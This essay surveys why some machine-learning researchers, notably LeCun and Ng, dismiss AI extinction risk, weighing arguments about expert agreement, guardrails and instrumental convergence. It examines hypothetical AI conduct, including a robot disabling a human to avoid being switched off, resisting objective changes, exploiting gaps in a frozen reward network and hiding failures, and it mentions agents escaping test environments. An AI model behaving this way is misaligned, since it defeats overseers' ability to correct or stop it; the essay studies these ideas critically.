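# Machine Learning Skeptics of AI Existential Risk and the Argument from Independent Agreement

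## Why does it matter that some AI experts outside effective altruism are not worried?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. The worry is usually about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People might build such a system, fail to give it aims compatible with their own, and then be unable to correct it or switch it off.

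AI researchers, including some of the most eminent, disagree about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn of catastrophe, but LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

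Much of the organised effort to reduce existential risk from AI comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The movement's early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. AI safety later became a major focus, and many adherents took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

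EA is also a major funder. Its best-known grantmaker in this area is Open Philanthropy, which now goes by the name Coefficient Giving and draws most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, as Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, recounts. Brownell (2023), in *Doom, Inc*, found that it had also funded both organisations behind the two famous open letters on AI of 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, and was paying the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate. (The Future of Life Institute replied that it had taken no Open Philanthropy money since 2020 and was not affiliated with EA.)

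It is natural to suspect that this money created the concern. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and LeCun says that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he means EA. A modest version of the suspicion seems quite plausible. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell that abundant EA funding was influencing which junior academics enter the field and what they study. The obvious problem with the stronger version, that hardly anyone would believe in the danger without the money, is that some people who never had any ties to EA believe in it too.

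### The argument from independent agreement

Call researchers unaffiliated if they have no funding, employment or membership ties to EA, whatever other ties they may have. The argument from independent agreement then goes as follows:

1. If EA's money and social circle had produced the belief that AI threatens humanity, unaffiliated researchers would mostly not share it.
2. Prominent unaffiliated researchers, Hinton and Bengio above all, do share it.
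3. They reached it separately, by thinking about the technology, and did not take it over from EA or from one another.
4. A conclusion that competent people reach separately is more likely to be true than one that they copy.

Conclusion: EA does not explain the concern, and the risk is probably real.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses an argument of this form against a similar suspicion, that AI companies invented the danger to raise their share prices or have their rivals regulated away. His main reply is that experts without ties to big companies are just as concerned as experts with them. The same reasoning applies to ties to EA. Alexander adds that the company leaders who warn of extinction were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This also applies to EA, since a grant cannot cause a belief that its recipient already held.

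The usual evidence for independent agreement is a single sentence from May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the others included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the two people who wrote the standard AI textbook, and professors from Chinese universities, and the Center verified each signature by email or personal contact. The list is impressive, but the sentence is easy to sign because it gives no probability, date or policy.

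### A sample chosen by its conclusion

A list of signatories leaves out whoever declined. The Center's press release mentions that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed, and The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) noted the absence of LeCun, who then led Meta's AI research. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the field whom Canadians often name alongside Hinton and Bengio, had already refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in training more powerful systems. Sutton had read the main books on AI risk and told Brownell, "I look for it, and I do not see an argument." Andrew Ng, who once headed the Google Brain research team, published a letter of disagreement within about a week of the statement, and academics such as Melanie Mitchell have their own objections. These skeptics are as independent of EA as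 Hinton is.

Only some prominent AI researchers outside effective altruism believe that AI poses an existential risk. Counting only those researchers as evidence of independent agreement means selecting people because they agree.

Suppose that of ten experts with no ties to effective altruism (EA), six think AI poses an existential risk and four do not. Someone defending the argument from independent agreement looks only for those who are worried, then reports that six experts outside EA agree the risk is real. This is true, but a listener will naturally assume that six out of six experts agreed. If the experts' opinions were no better than coin tosses, all six would say the risk is real only about 1.6% of the time. Their agreement therefore seems to need an explanation, and an attractive explanation is that the risk is real.

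Now take the full report: six worry and four do not. Ten coin tosses give six or more heads in 386 of 1,024 possible sequences, which is about 38% of the time. There is not much left to explain. What is worse, the first report would have been word for word the same if the pool had contained a hundred experts and ninety-four of them were unworried, because the search only ever collected the worriers. (The opposite report, that four unaffiliated experts find the fear baseless, would be just as misleading.)

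Citing only the worried experts is enough to rebut the claim that nobody would believe in AI risk without EA's money, because that takes only a few clear counterexamples, and the four unworried experts don't undermine them. But moving from "some outsiders believe it" to "it is probably true" requires counting the unworried experts too. Alexander's case is stronger on this point than the usual appeal to Hinton and Bengio because it draws on a survey of AI researchers, which includes those who aren't worried.

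In 2024 Hinton put his own estimate of the existential threat at more than 50%, but he said that a plausible figure was more like 10 to 20% once he took into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

### Unaffiliated does not mean independent

The argument also depends on the experts having reached their view separately, and a lack of EA ties does not establish that. Two experts are statistically independent when their errors do not come from the same source, which is a much harder condition to meet than having no EA grant.

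Bengio told Brownell that he does not consider himself an effective altruist and has no affiliation with either of the organisations behind the open letters. But he has also written that a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell was a turning point in his awareness of the risk, and Russell's research centre at Berkeley receives money from Open Philanthropy and another set of EA funds. None of this is improper, and the grants do not show that money shaped what Russell wrote. Still, if Russell's reasoning contains a mistake, Bengio and everyone else it persuaded may well have made the same mistake, and treating their views as independent evidence would count that mistake several times.

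Something similar is true of the signatures. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, emailed the May 2023 statement to Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, under the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Brena eventually declined. Anyone who signed mainly because of those names added little independent judgement, but it is hard to say how many people did so.

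A shared influence of this kind, which pushes several experts towards the same view, is called a common cause. Common causes can also affect experts who are not worried. None of Meta's leaders signed the statement, for example, and working for the same company may have influenced them all.

### Four ways of not being worried

"Not worried" covers several different opinions, not all of which conflict with those of concerned experts, meaning experts who think existential risk from AI is large enough to justify action now. A skeptic may take any of four positions on that view.

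Some skeptics think the risk is negligible. LeCun holds this view, and so did Ng in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter that followed the extinction statement, where he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". These skeptics contradict every concerned expert, since if there is no appreciable risk, there is nothing to act on.

Another position is that the risk is real but remote. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) concedes that building superintelligent systems looks "extremely risky" until researchers make progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. But it argues that there is plenty of time, and repeats a remark credited to Ng in 2015 that compares such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. (Brookings discloses that Meta is one of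 its donors and says that donations do not influence its findings.) This position contradicts experts who expect a catastrophe within a few years, but it is compatible with the view that the danger is decades off and the safeguards will take decades to build. The commentary itself supports continued alignment research. Its position rested on the claim that the AI agents of mid-2025 were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician, so it needs to be checked against each new generation of systems.

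Some critics think extinction is the wrong priority. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ng cites, calls talk of doom a distraction from harms such as discrimination, surveillance and data theft. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch says in its *Position Paper* that it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, the sole focus. By itself, this view is about where attention should go, and someone could hold it while giving extinction a probability of 5%. It conflicts with the position of a concerned expert who would take attention away from present harms, but not with that of one who wants both addressed. The May 2023 statement calls only for ranking extinction alongside other large risks.

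Finally, a skeptic may think that nobody can make a meaningful estimate, because there is no track record or tested theory to base one on. Hinton, for example, gave figures of above 50% and between 10 and 20%, depending on how far he deferred to his colleagues, and neither was based on a measured frequency. But this objection applies equally to anyone who is confident that the probability is close to zero. It also does not count against experts who are concerned precisely because nobody understands these systems well enough to estimate the risk, which was part of Bengio's case for a pause in 2023.

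If each of the four unworried experts in the group of ten holds a different one of these positions, only one of them flatly contradicts all six worried experts, so the disagreement is narrower than the six-to-four split made it look. The worried experts' positions need the same sorting. Brena signed the March 2023 letter because of job losses and the taking of people's data without consent, and he considers the idea of AI wiping out humanity "anthropomorphic". Counting every signature on that letter as evidence of worry about existential risk would therefore misrepresent his view.

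### Ng and Hinton call for a consensus

Ng ended his letter by promising to talk to people who did see how AI could lead to human extinction, and in June 2023 he and Hinton recorded a conversation. Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution* reports that they agreed AI researchers need to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists have in broadly agreeing that human activity is the main cause of global warming. Hinton wanted this because policymakers will ask researchers for technical advice, and as long as researchers disagree, others can easily "cherry-pick opinions that suit their agendas". Cherry-picking is also the fault in the example of the ten experts, and Hinton is the expert people pick most often.

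They also suggested that researchers might first reach agreement on whether large language models (LLMs), the systems trained to predict text that underlie today's chatbots, understand what they are saying. Hinton thinks they do. He argues that to predict the next word well, a model must build up features of meaning and learn how they interact, which goes beyond counting which words occur together and resembles what brains do. He expected that researchers who came to agree about understanding would also move closer on the risks. That seems right, since someone who regards an LLM as a table of word statistics has little reason to fear its successors. But agreement about understanding would not settle every disagreement about risk, because a system could understand a great deal and still be easy to control.

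AI experts have not reached the consensus. In August 2026, Hinton and Ng shared a stage in Las Vegas with Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who created the ImageNet dataset. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) describes much the same division. Hinton called recent escapes of AI systems from their test environments "scary". Ng and Li acknowledged the cybersecurity risks but were more troubled by extreme rhetoric, which Ng blamed partly on AI labs that want laws against freely available competitors.

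Some writers who are worried about AI treat the disagreement among experts as support for their view. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that LeCun and Ng dissent, but argues that such division is a sign of an immature field that is building powerful machines it does not understand. Nearly every scientist on the Manhattan Project, by contrast, would have granted that global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe. A divided field does indeed give no assurance of safety, but this reply also weakens the argument from independent agreement, because if the field is too immature for LeCun's confidence to count for much, Hinton's alarm must count for somewhat less too.

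### The Coxon resignation

The dispute became very public on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In posts on X, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely think it might kill all of us by the end of the decade. The Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon's complaint is that the companies' safety work is inadequate given the pressure of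 competition, not that it is fake. He thinks researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop.

Colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, said that concern generally increases with seniority (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "I agree with Jacob much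 more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

These statements are good evidence of what senior people at the labs believe. They are rather weak evidence of independent agreement, because several of the speakers work for one company, and Anthropic's early staff and funders had close links to EA.

The opponents immediately attacked those links, and very little of their response addressed whether the warning was true. A Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop, and within a week the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. LeCun told Forlini that EA is "super toxic" and that its adherents in the labs suffer from "paranoia".

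In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that Coxon belonged to an EA network that feared AI before he joined either company, and that this network helped spread his message. Goertzel therefore rejects the popular story that a programmer took a fresh look at his work and recoiled. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which is a fair answer to anyone who thinks he was promoting the company for money. But Goertzel accepts that the fear "seems heartfelt" and disputes only where it came from. If Goertzel is right about the history, Coxon's resignation, however sincere, is weak evidence of what researchers outside EA conclude when they look at the technology for themselves.

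## Why do Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng dismiss the risk of extinction?

LeCun and Ng responded to the alarm over Coxon's resignation in almost the same words. On 17 September 2026, Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of existential risk were "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). On 12 October, LeCun told a panel in Seoul that an AI takeover was just science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). But their arguments differ. LeCun has a theory of what today's AI lacks and a design for something better and safer. Ng mainly challenges people who are worried to spell out how AI would kill everyone, and he doubts that they can.

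### LeCun's argument

LeCun's papers, talks and interviews add up to something like this:

1. LLMs lack an adequate world model, an internal representation of how their surroundings behave, and they cannot really plan. They are therefore not capable enough to take over.
2. More intelligent systems will come, but intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate.
3. People will set the objectives of those systems and build guardrails into them.
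4. Engineers will find and fix the remaining faults gradually, as they did with jet engines.

Conclusion: there is no appreciable risk that AI will wipe out humanity.

LeCun has made similar arguments in his latest statements. Forlini reports that in the interview of 1 October 2026, LeCun had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents of AI agents going rogue, which he blamed on poor oversight and bad system design. In Seoul, he said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that developers can fine-tune LLMs (train them further) not to give dangerous answers. He also said that AI development is safer than building jets if people set proper safety standards, and that no superpowered AI will suddenly appear, because progress comes gradually in many fields.

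LeCun has said there is "no question" in his mind that machines will eventually match people in every domain. At one conference he thought human-level AI was possible within five to ten years, though probably not with LLMs, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. By May 2026 he was telling Axios, in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, that it would not come for "quite a while". On either timetable, the weakness of LLMs offers only temporary protection. LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, is trying to build systems that have world models and can plan, which would end that protection. If it succeeds, the argument will depend entirely on the other three premises.

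### What language models lack

LeCun set out his objections to LLMs in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Google's James Manyika. An LLM can predict the next word because a language has a finite number of words, so it can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and LeCun thinks that text alone leaves out most of what a child learns by looking. He often says that all the public text on the internet comes to about 100 trillion bytes, roughly the amount of data that reaches a child's visual cortex in the first four years of life (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*).

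A world model, in LeCun's sense, takes the present state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the state that would follow:

next state = f(present state, action)

A system with such a model can try out actions before taking them, so it can search for a sequence that reaches its goal even in a situation it has never met. A pure LLM produces one word after another and does no such search. LeCun says people must therefore train it for every kind of situation it may encounter, which is impossible because there is always a long tail of questions that the training did not cover. A system that had seemed very smart can look stupid on those questions.

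From this he concludes that LLMs will never reach humanlike intelligence, as he told an audience at Davos in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder reports that in a debate with the physicist Adam Brown, who worried about AI systems that form their own goals and deceive people, LeCun replied that the danger arises only if systems become autonomous, and that LLMs cannot truly plan.

LeCun's description fits a pure LLM, but he concedes to Manyika that some current systems are no longer pure LLMs. They generate many candidate answers and use a second neural network to pick the best, which he calls a very primitive kind of search. In June 2026 he granted that LLMs are superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. In Seoul he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in all of mathematics and software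 development.

That is a very large exception. Proving a new theorem or reworking a big program takes many steps that depend on one another, so a system that can do it is doing something that works like planning, even if LeCun dislikes the method. Software is also where a takeover would most plausibly begin, and an AI does not need to understand how physical objects move to copy itself to another computer.

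The step from "not humanlike" to "not dangerous" is also weaker than it looks. LeCun once pointed out that a virus is "infinitely less intelligent than you, but it can still kill you". He was arguing that clever machines would be vulnerable to simple attacks, but his point also implies that something could be dangerous to people without matching their intelligence. LeCun is probably right that LLMs are a poor basis for a household robot, but this is only modest reassurance about systems that act through computers.

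### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

LeCun's best-known argument against an AI takeover is that intelligence does not supply its own goals. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made it in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), which defines intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal. They argue that people conflate intelligence with dominance because we descend from primates among whom intelligence helped individuals gain status. Horns also help an animal win fights, but growing horns does not make it want to fight. Orangutans are highly intelligent but mostly live alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems have not gone through anything comparable, so LeCun and Zador conclude that their intelligence can serve whatever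 goals people choose.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects a sufficiently intelligent machine to start craving power, as in films. The more serious worry is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. On this view, an AI could seek power without being built to want it, because power helps with nearly any goal. Hinton gave a version of this argument in September 2026, when he warned that an AI might derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people, even if no human had malicious aims (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

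LeCun had heard the argument long before. When he posted the Scientific American essay on Facebook in 2019, Stuart Russell, Bengio, Zador and others debated it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange.

Russell offered a toy example. He used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Say that the coffee is worth 1 and that the human switches the robot off with probability *p*. The robot's expected reward is then:

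- 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone
- 1 if it presses the button

Pressing is better by *p*, so the best policy is to press, however small *p* is. Russell argued that the robot does this without any hatred, survival instinct or desire for power.

LeCun gave five replies. First, he argued, once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off. Second, only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms. He compared worrying about such a machine to worrying that cars without brakes would kill people, since he saw no reason anyone would leave out the brakes. Third, designers could add new terms when they discovered bad behaviour, much as education and laws do for people. Fourth, people could physically attack even a superintelligent machine. Fifth, a second machine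 built only to neutralise the first would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

The reply about safeguard terms works in Russell's example. Suppose the designers subtract a penalty *c* from the robot's reward whenever it disables the human. Pressing the button then earns 1 − *c*, which is more than 1 − *p* only if *c* is smaller than *p*. If the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot off, any penalty above 0.01 keeps the human safe.

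But the penalty applies only to what the designers thought of. The robot could lock the kitchen door, or send the human on an errand, and either would get it the full reward of 1 at no penalty. Zador unintentionally supplied an example. He objected that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch instead. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid. (Zador's other objection, that a robot which is not all-powerful would risk retaliation, is better. It gives the robot a reason to behave, though only while people are strong enough to retaliate.)

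LeCun and Russell therefore largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about how hard it is to write an objective without dangerous gaps. LeCun said that he understood instrumental convergence but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligence and foolish enough to give it moronic objectives.

Their main test case was Facebook, LeCun's employer at the time, which he said had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and then had to take it out. LeCun thought the story unremarkable, because people correct bad side effects when they appear. Both descriptions are accurate. Facebook's engineers could change the objective because their software could not resist them, and the dispute is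 over whether this would stay true of a much more capable system.

Towards the end, LeCun said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be updatable, and people must update them whenever bad effects emerge. He suggested that they still disagreed about how likely people are to accidentally build a system that is powerful enough to threaten humanity and whose objective they cannot change.

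The coffee problem also applies to updates. A robot given a different objective will not fetch the coffee, so by its present objective, being rewritten is as bad as being switched off. LeCun answered that people can physically modify a machine's firmware, the basic software built into it, but they can do so only if the machine does not stop them.

LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hard-wired drives, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate. This seems to be his weakest reply. Orangutans don't plan years ahead, and for an agent that chooses its actions by calculation, a subgoal matters exactly as much as it helps with the main goal. LeCun wants to build that kind of agent.

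Bengio acted as a mediator in 2019 and took a position somewhere in between. He thought it unclear whether people could handle misaligned objectives but "reasonable to think" that they would learn to. He also suggested that LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell, given the stakes, was not. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Bengio was warning of hyperintelligent machines with their own "preservation goals". LeCun and Bengio both met Russell's argument in the same thread, and their views have since moved further apart. LeCun has heard the case for concern, so his dissent is more informative than a dismissal by someone who has not looked at it.

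### How LeCun's proposed AI would work

In 2019 LeCun also complained that the discussion was premature. He wrote that until someone had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for autonomous AI, they were arguing about the sex of angels. Three years later, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposed such a design. He has since promoted it as objective-driven AI, and he told a Harvard audience that it would be able to reason and plan and yet be "steerable and safe" (LeCun, 2024, *Objective-Driven AI*).

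The architecture has six modules, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes: a configurator, a perception module, a world model, a cost module, an actor and a short-term memory. They would work together roughly like this:

1. The configurator takes a task and adjusts the other modules for it.
2. The perception module estimates the present state of the world from the sensors.
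3. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
4. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
5. The cost module scores those states. The lower the cost, the better the plan.
6. The actor changes the sequence to bring the cost down. It does not have to guess blindly, because the modules are differentiable: the system can calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost.
7. The system carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again. The short-term memory keeps a record of states and costs.

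The world model would predict abstract summaries rather than every detail. LeCun compares it to the law that relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. His method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains one network to summarize an input such as a video and another to predict the next summary. The main difficulty is "collapse", in which the first network produces the same summary for every input, making prediction easy but useless. LeCun says AMI Labs' video models can already flag physically impossible events.

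For safety, the cost module is the important part. It adds two quantities for each predicted state *s*:

cost(*s*) = intrinsic cost(*s*) + critic(*s*)

The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures the system's immediate "discomfort", LeCun's rough equivalent of pain or hunger. The critic is a trained network that estimates future discomfort. Guardrails would be extra terms in the sum of the two.

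Suppose a delivery robot picks the route with the lowest cost, measured as the number of seconds the trip takes, and a guardrail adds 1,000 if the world model predicts that the robot will hit someone. A shortcut through a crowded kitchen takes 40 seconds but involves a predicted collision, so its cost is 1,040. The long way round takes 55 seconds and has a cost of 55, so the robot goes that way.

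This is what LeCun means when he says, in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that such systems would be safe "by design" and not by fine-tuning. The advantage is real, because fine-tuning gives an LLM a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, whereas the robot checks every plan against its guardrails before it acts. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an assessment from the AI safety community, adds that such a system would be much easier to interpret, because it plans explicitly and its world model only predicts.

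In Seoul, LeCun offered fine-tuning as a reason not to worry about LLMs. This is a little odd, because his own objection to fine-tuning, that it always leaves a long tail of cases uncovered, surely applies to dangerous requests as much as to trick questions.

### Do the guardrails assume that alignment is already solved?

The delivery robot stays safe only if its world model predicts the collision and its sensors recognise a person. If someone is lying on the kitchen floor and the robot classifies them as a rug, the cost module gives the shortcut a cost of 40 and the robot takes it. A better planner does not fix this and may make it worse, because it searches for low-cost plans, and some of the lowest-cost plans are those whose harm the cost module fails to register.

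That is a problem even when the harm is easy to define. The guardrails of a superintelligent system would also have to cover deception, manipulation and the gradual removal of human control, which nobody knows how to write as cost terms. *Safety Implications* notes that LeCun's paper mentions cost terms for safety guardrails but does not specify them.

The most detailed criticism is *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* by the safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023). Byrnes collected everything specific in LeCun's paper about the intrinsic cost, which came to a few paragraphs. He argues that some of the drives LeCun suggests, namely hunger, pain and curiosity, would push a capable system towards independence. For example, a system that minimises hunger, meaning a low battery, has a reason to make sure that no human can refuse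 to recharge it. Byrnes argues that removing these drives would not be enough, because the system probably needs curiosity to learn at all, and because a wish to design a better solar cell would create the same incentives.

LeCun also proposes drives that would make the system kind, such as finding human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. The paper does not explain how to build them, so Byrnes tried to fill in the details. People could watch video from the robot and score each frame for whether a nearby human is happy, whether anyone is praising the robot, and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers could train a network on those scores, freeze it and install it in the cost module. But a robot could then score extremely well by strapping people to beds and keeping them on a heroin drip, because they would be close by, look blissful and thank the robot for keeping the drip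 on.

Byrnes offers this behavior as an example, not a prediction. He argues that the frozen network has to evaluate situations unlike any the human scorers saw, and that the critic has to do the same when it estimates the cost of new plans. The planner searches for whatever gets the best score, including any situation that both networks evaluate incorrectly. Researchers do not know how to make neural networks reliable under these conditions.

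Bengio had raised much the same difficulty in 2019. LeCun had suggested that if AI systems became clever enough to foil people's attempts to set their objectives, people could build equally powerful AI systems to set those objectives. He compared these to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which tries to judge whether an image is real or was produced by a second network. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that the method does not work if the judge stays fixed while the other network optimises against it.

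LeCun's paper is also in some tension with his 2019 Facebook thread, where his main safeguard was that people could change a machine's objective whenever problems appeared. In the paper, the intrinsic cost must be immutable, closed both to learning and to outside modification, so that the system does not drift towards bad behaviour. This protects a well-designed objective from tampering by the system, but it could also stop people from correcting a flawed one. LeCun may intend for developers to replace the module between versions, or for the trainable critic to make the corrections, but the critic only learns to predict the intrinsic cost and would inherit its mistakes.

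It may still be possible to make the design safe. Byrnes himself thinks it might lead to controllable and kind AI if someone solves the technical problem, and he urges LeCun to work on it. A reply to him, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to the architecture that might address his objections. While LeCun would give AI goals and constrain them, Bengio is working on a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and would only try to give truthful answers, because he thinks systems that optimise for outcomes can develop hidden objectives, as Fortune (2026) reported in January.

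So the guardrails assume that alignment is solved, or at least that someone will solve it in time. LeCun's architecture has a place for a solution but does not supply one. When he says that future AI will be safe because it will have guardrails, he is predicting that people will find a solution, and his published work gives little reason for his near-certainty.

### Will engineers fix the faults as they did with jet engines?

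LeCun would probably reply that nobody can work out how to make a technology safe before building it. He has argued that people who think AI is dangerous cannot imagine how anyone would make it safe, but that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe either, because nobody had built one. According to 21st Century Chronicle, he expects AI to become extremely reliable, as turbojets eventually did. He accepts that there will be mistakes along the way, and pointed out in 2019 that early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts.

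The history gives some reason for optimism. Engineers mostly make complicated machines safe by building them, watching them fail and improving them. A theory of AI safety written before anyone had built an LLM would have missed a great deal. If AI progress is as gradual as LeCun expects, engineers will have plenty of small failures to learn from.

The method works only if engineers notice the failure, survive it and can still change the design afterwards. Air crashes meet all three conditions. An AI that hides its failures breaks the first condition, and one that resists modification breaks the third. At the end of the 2019 exchange, Bengio argued that as people build more powerful systems, misalignment becomes easier to exploit and more harmful, leaving less time and warning to react.

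Aviation also became safe under pressure from regulators and accident investigators. In Seoul, LeCun said only that AI would be safer than jets given proper safety standards. Many concerned experts would readily agree, but would ask whether those standards exist.

In 2019 LeCun went further and claimed that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Nobody designed fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but they pursued profit, foresaw the warming decades ahead, and outmanoeuvred the people who tried to stop them. One can doubt that climate change threatens human survival, but LeCun had already partly conceded that an existential threat can arise without being designed. Earlier in the same thread, he said that laws correct the misaligned objectives of corporations and governments, and that the occasional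 failure of this correction is a more immediate existential threat than AI.

LeCun's premise about gradual engineering is the most important of his four, because he falls back on it whenever the others are challenged. It is also the hardest to test in advance, since it could hold for many years and then fail once AI systems are capable enough to interfere with their own correction.

### Ng's one in ten million

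Ng's case is shorter and includes a number. Constantin recalls his estimate that AI has about a one-in-10-million chance of wiping out humanity within 100 years. The figure comes from *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023), which he submitted to a forum that Senate leaders held on 6 December of that year. He recommended making a Fermi estimate by listing the steps that must happen, guessing the probability of each and multiplying the probabilities. His example was a scenario in which an AI takes over and wipes out humanity within 100 years.

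| Step | Ng's estimate | His reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Less than 0.1% | Today's advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm |
| Other leading AI systems do not identify it and stop it | Less than 1% | Companies, universities and society are getting better at identifying AI risks |
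| The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone | Less than 1% | This probably means making Earth uninhabitable, and tools such as nuclear weapons have safeguards |

The product 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 is one in 10 million. Ng adds that at that rate, the expected wait before AI wipes out humanity is about a billion years.

Ng called the calculation hypothetical, said its assumptions were debatable, and asked for a more rigorous study, so it is a bit unfair to quote the number as his measured view of the odds. The number does reflect what he thinks, though, because he also wrote that, regardless, he believed the risk of this scenario to be "vanishingly small".

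The arithmetic is correct and the method is sensible, but the inputs are questionable. Ng justifies the 0.1% by saying that AI systems already know what people want. A system can know this without being motivated to do it, just as a con artist can. Hinton's complaint is that current systems mainly pursue whatever goal they have been given, not human well-being. Ng's reason also concerns the systems of 2023, while his estimate covers every leading system built over the next hundred years.

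Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Ng's second probability must therefore assume that a leading AI system already has a goal that involves killing everyone. Such a system would have good reason to hide, and if it is good at hiding from other AIs, it is probably also good at getting hold of weapons or manipulating the people who control them. Ng bases his two figures of 1% on how well society handles AI in general, not on how well it would handle such a system.

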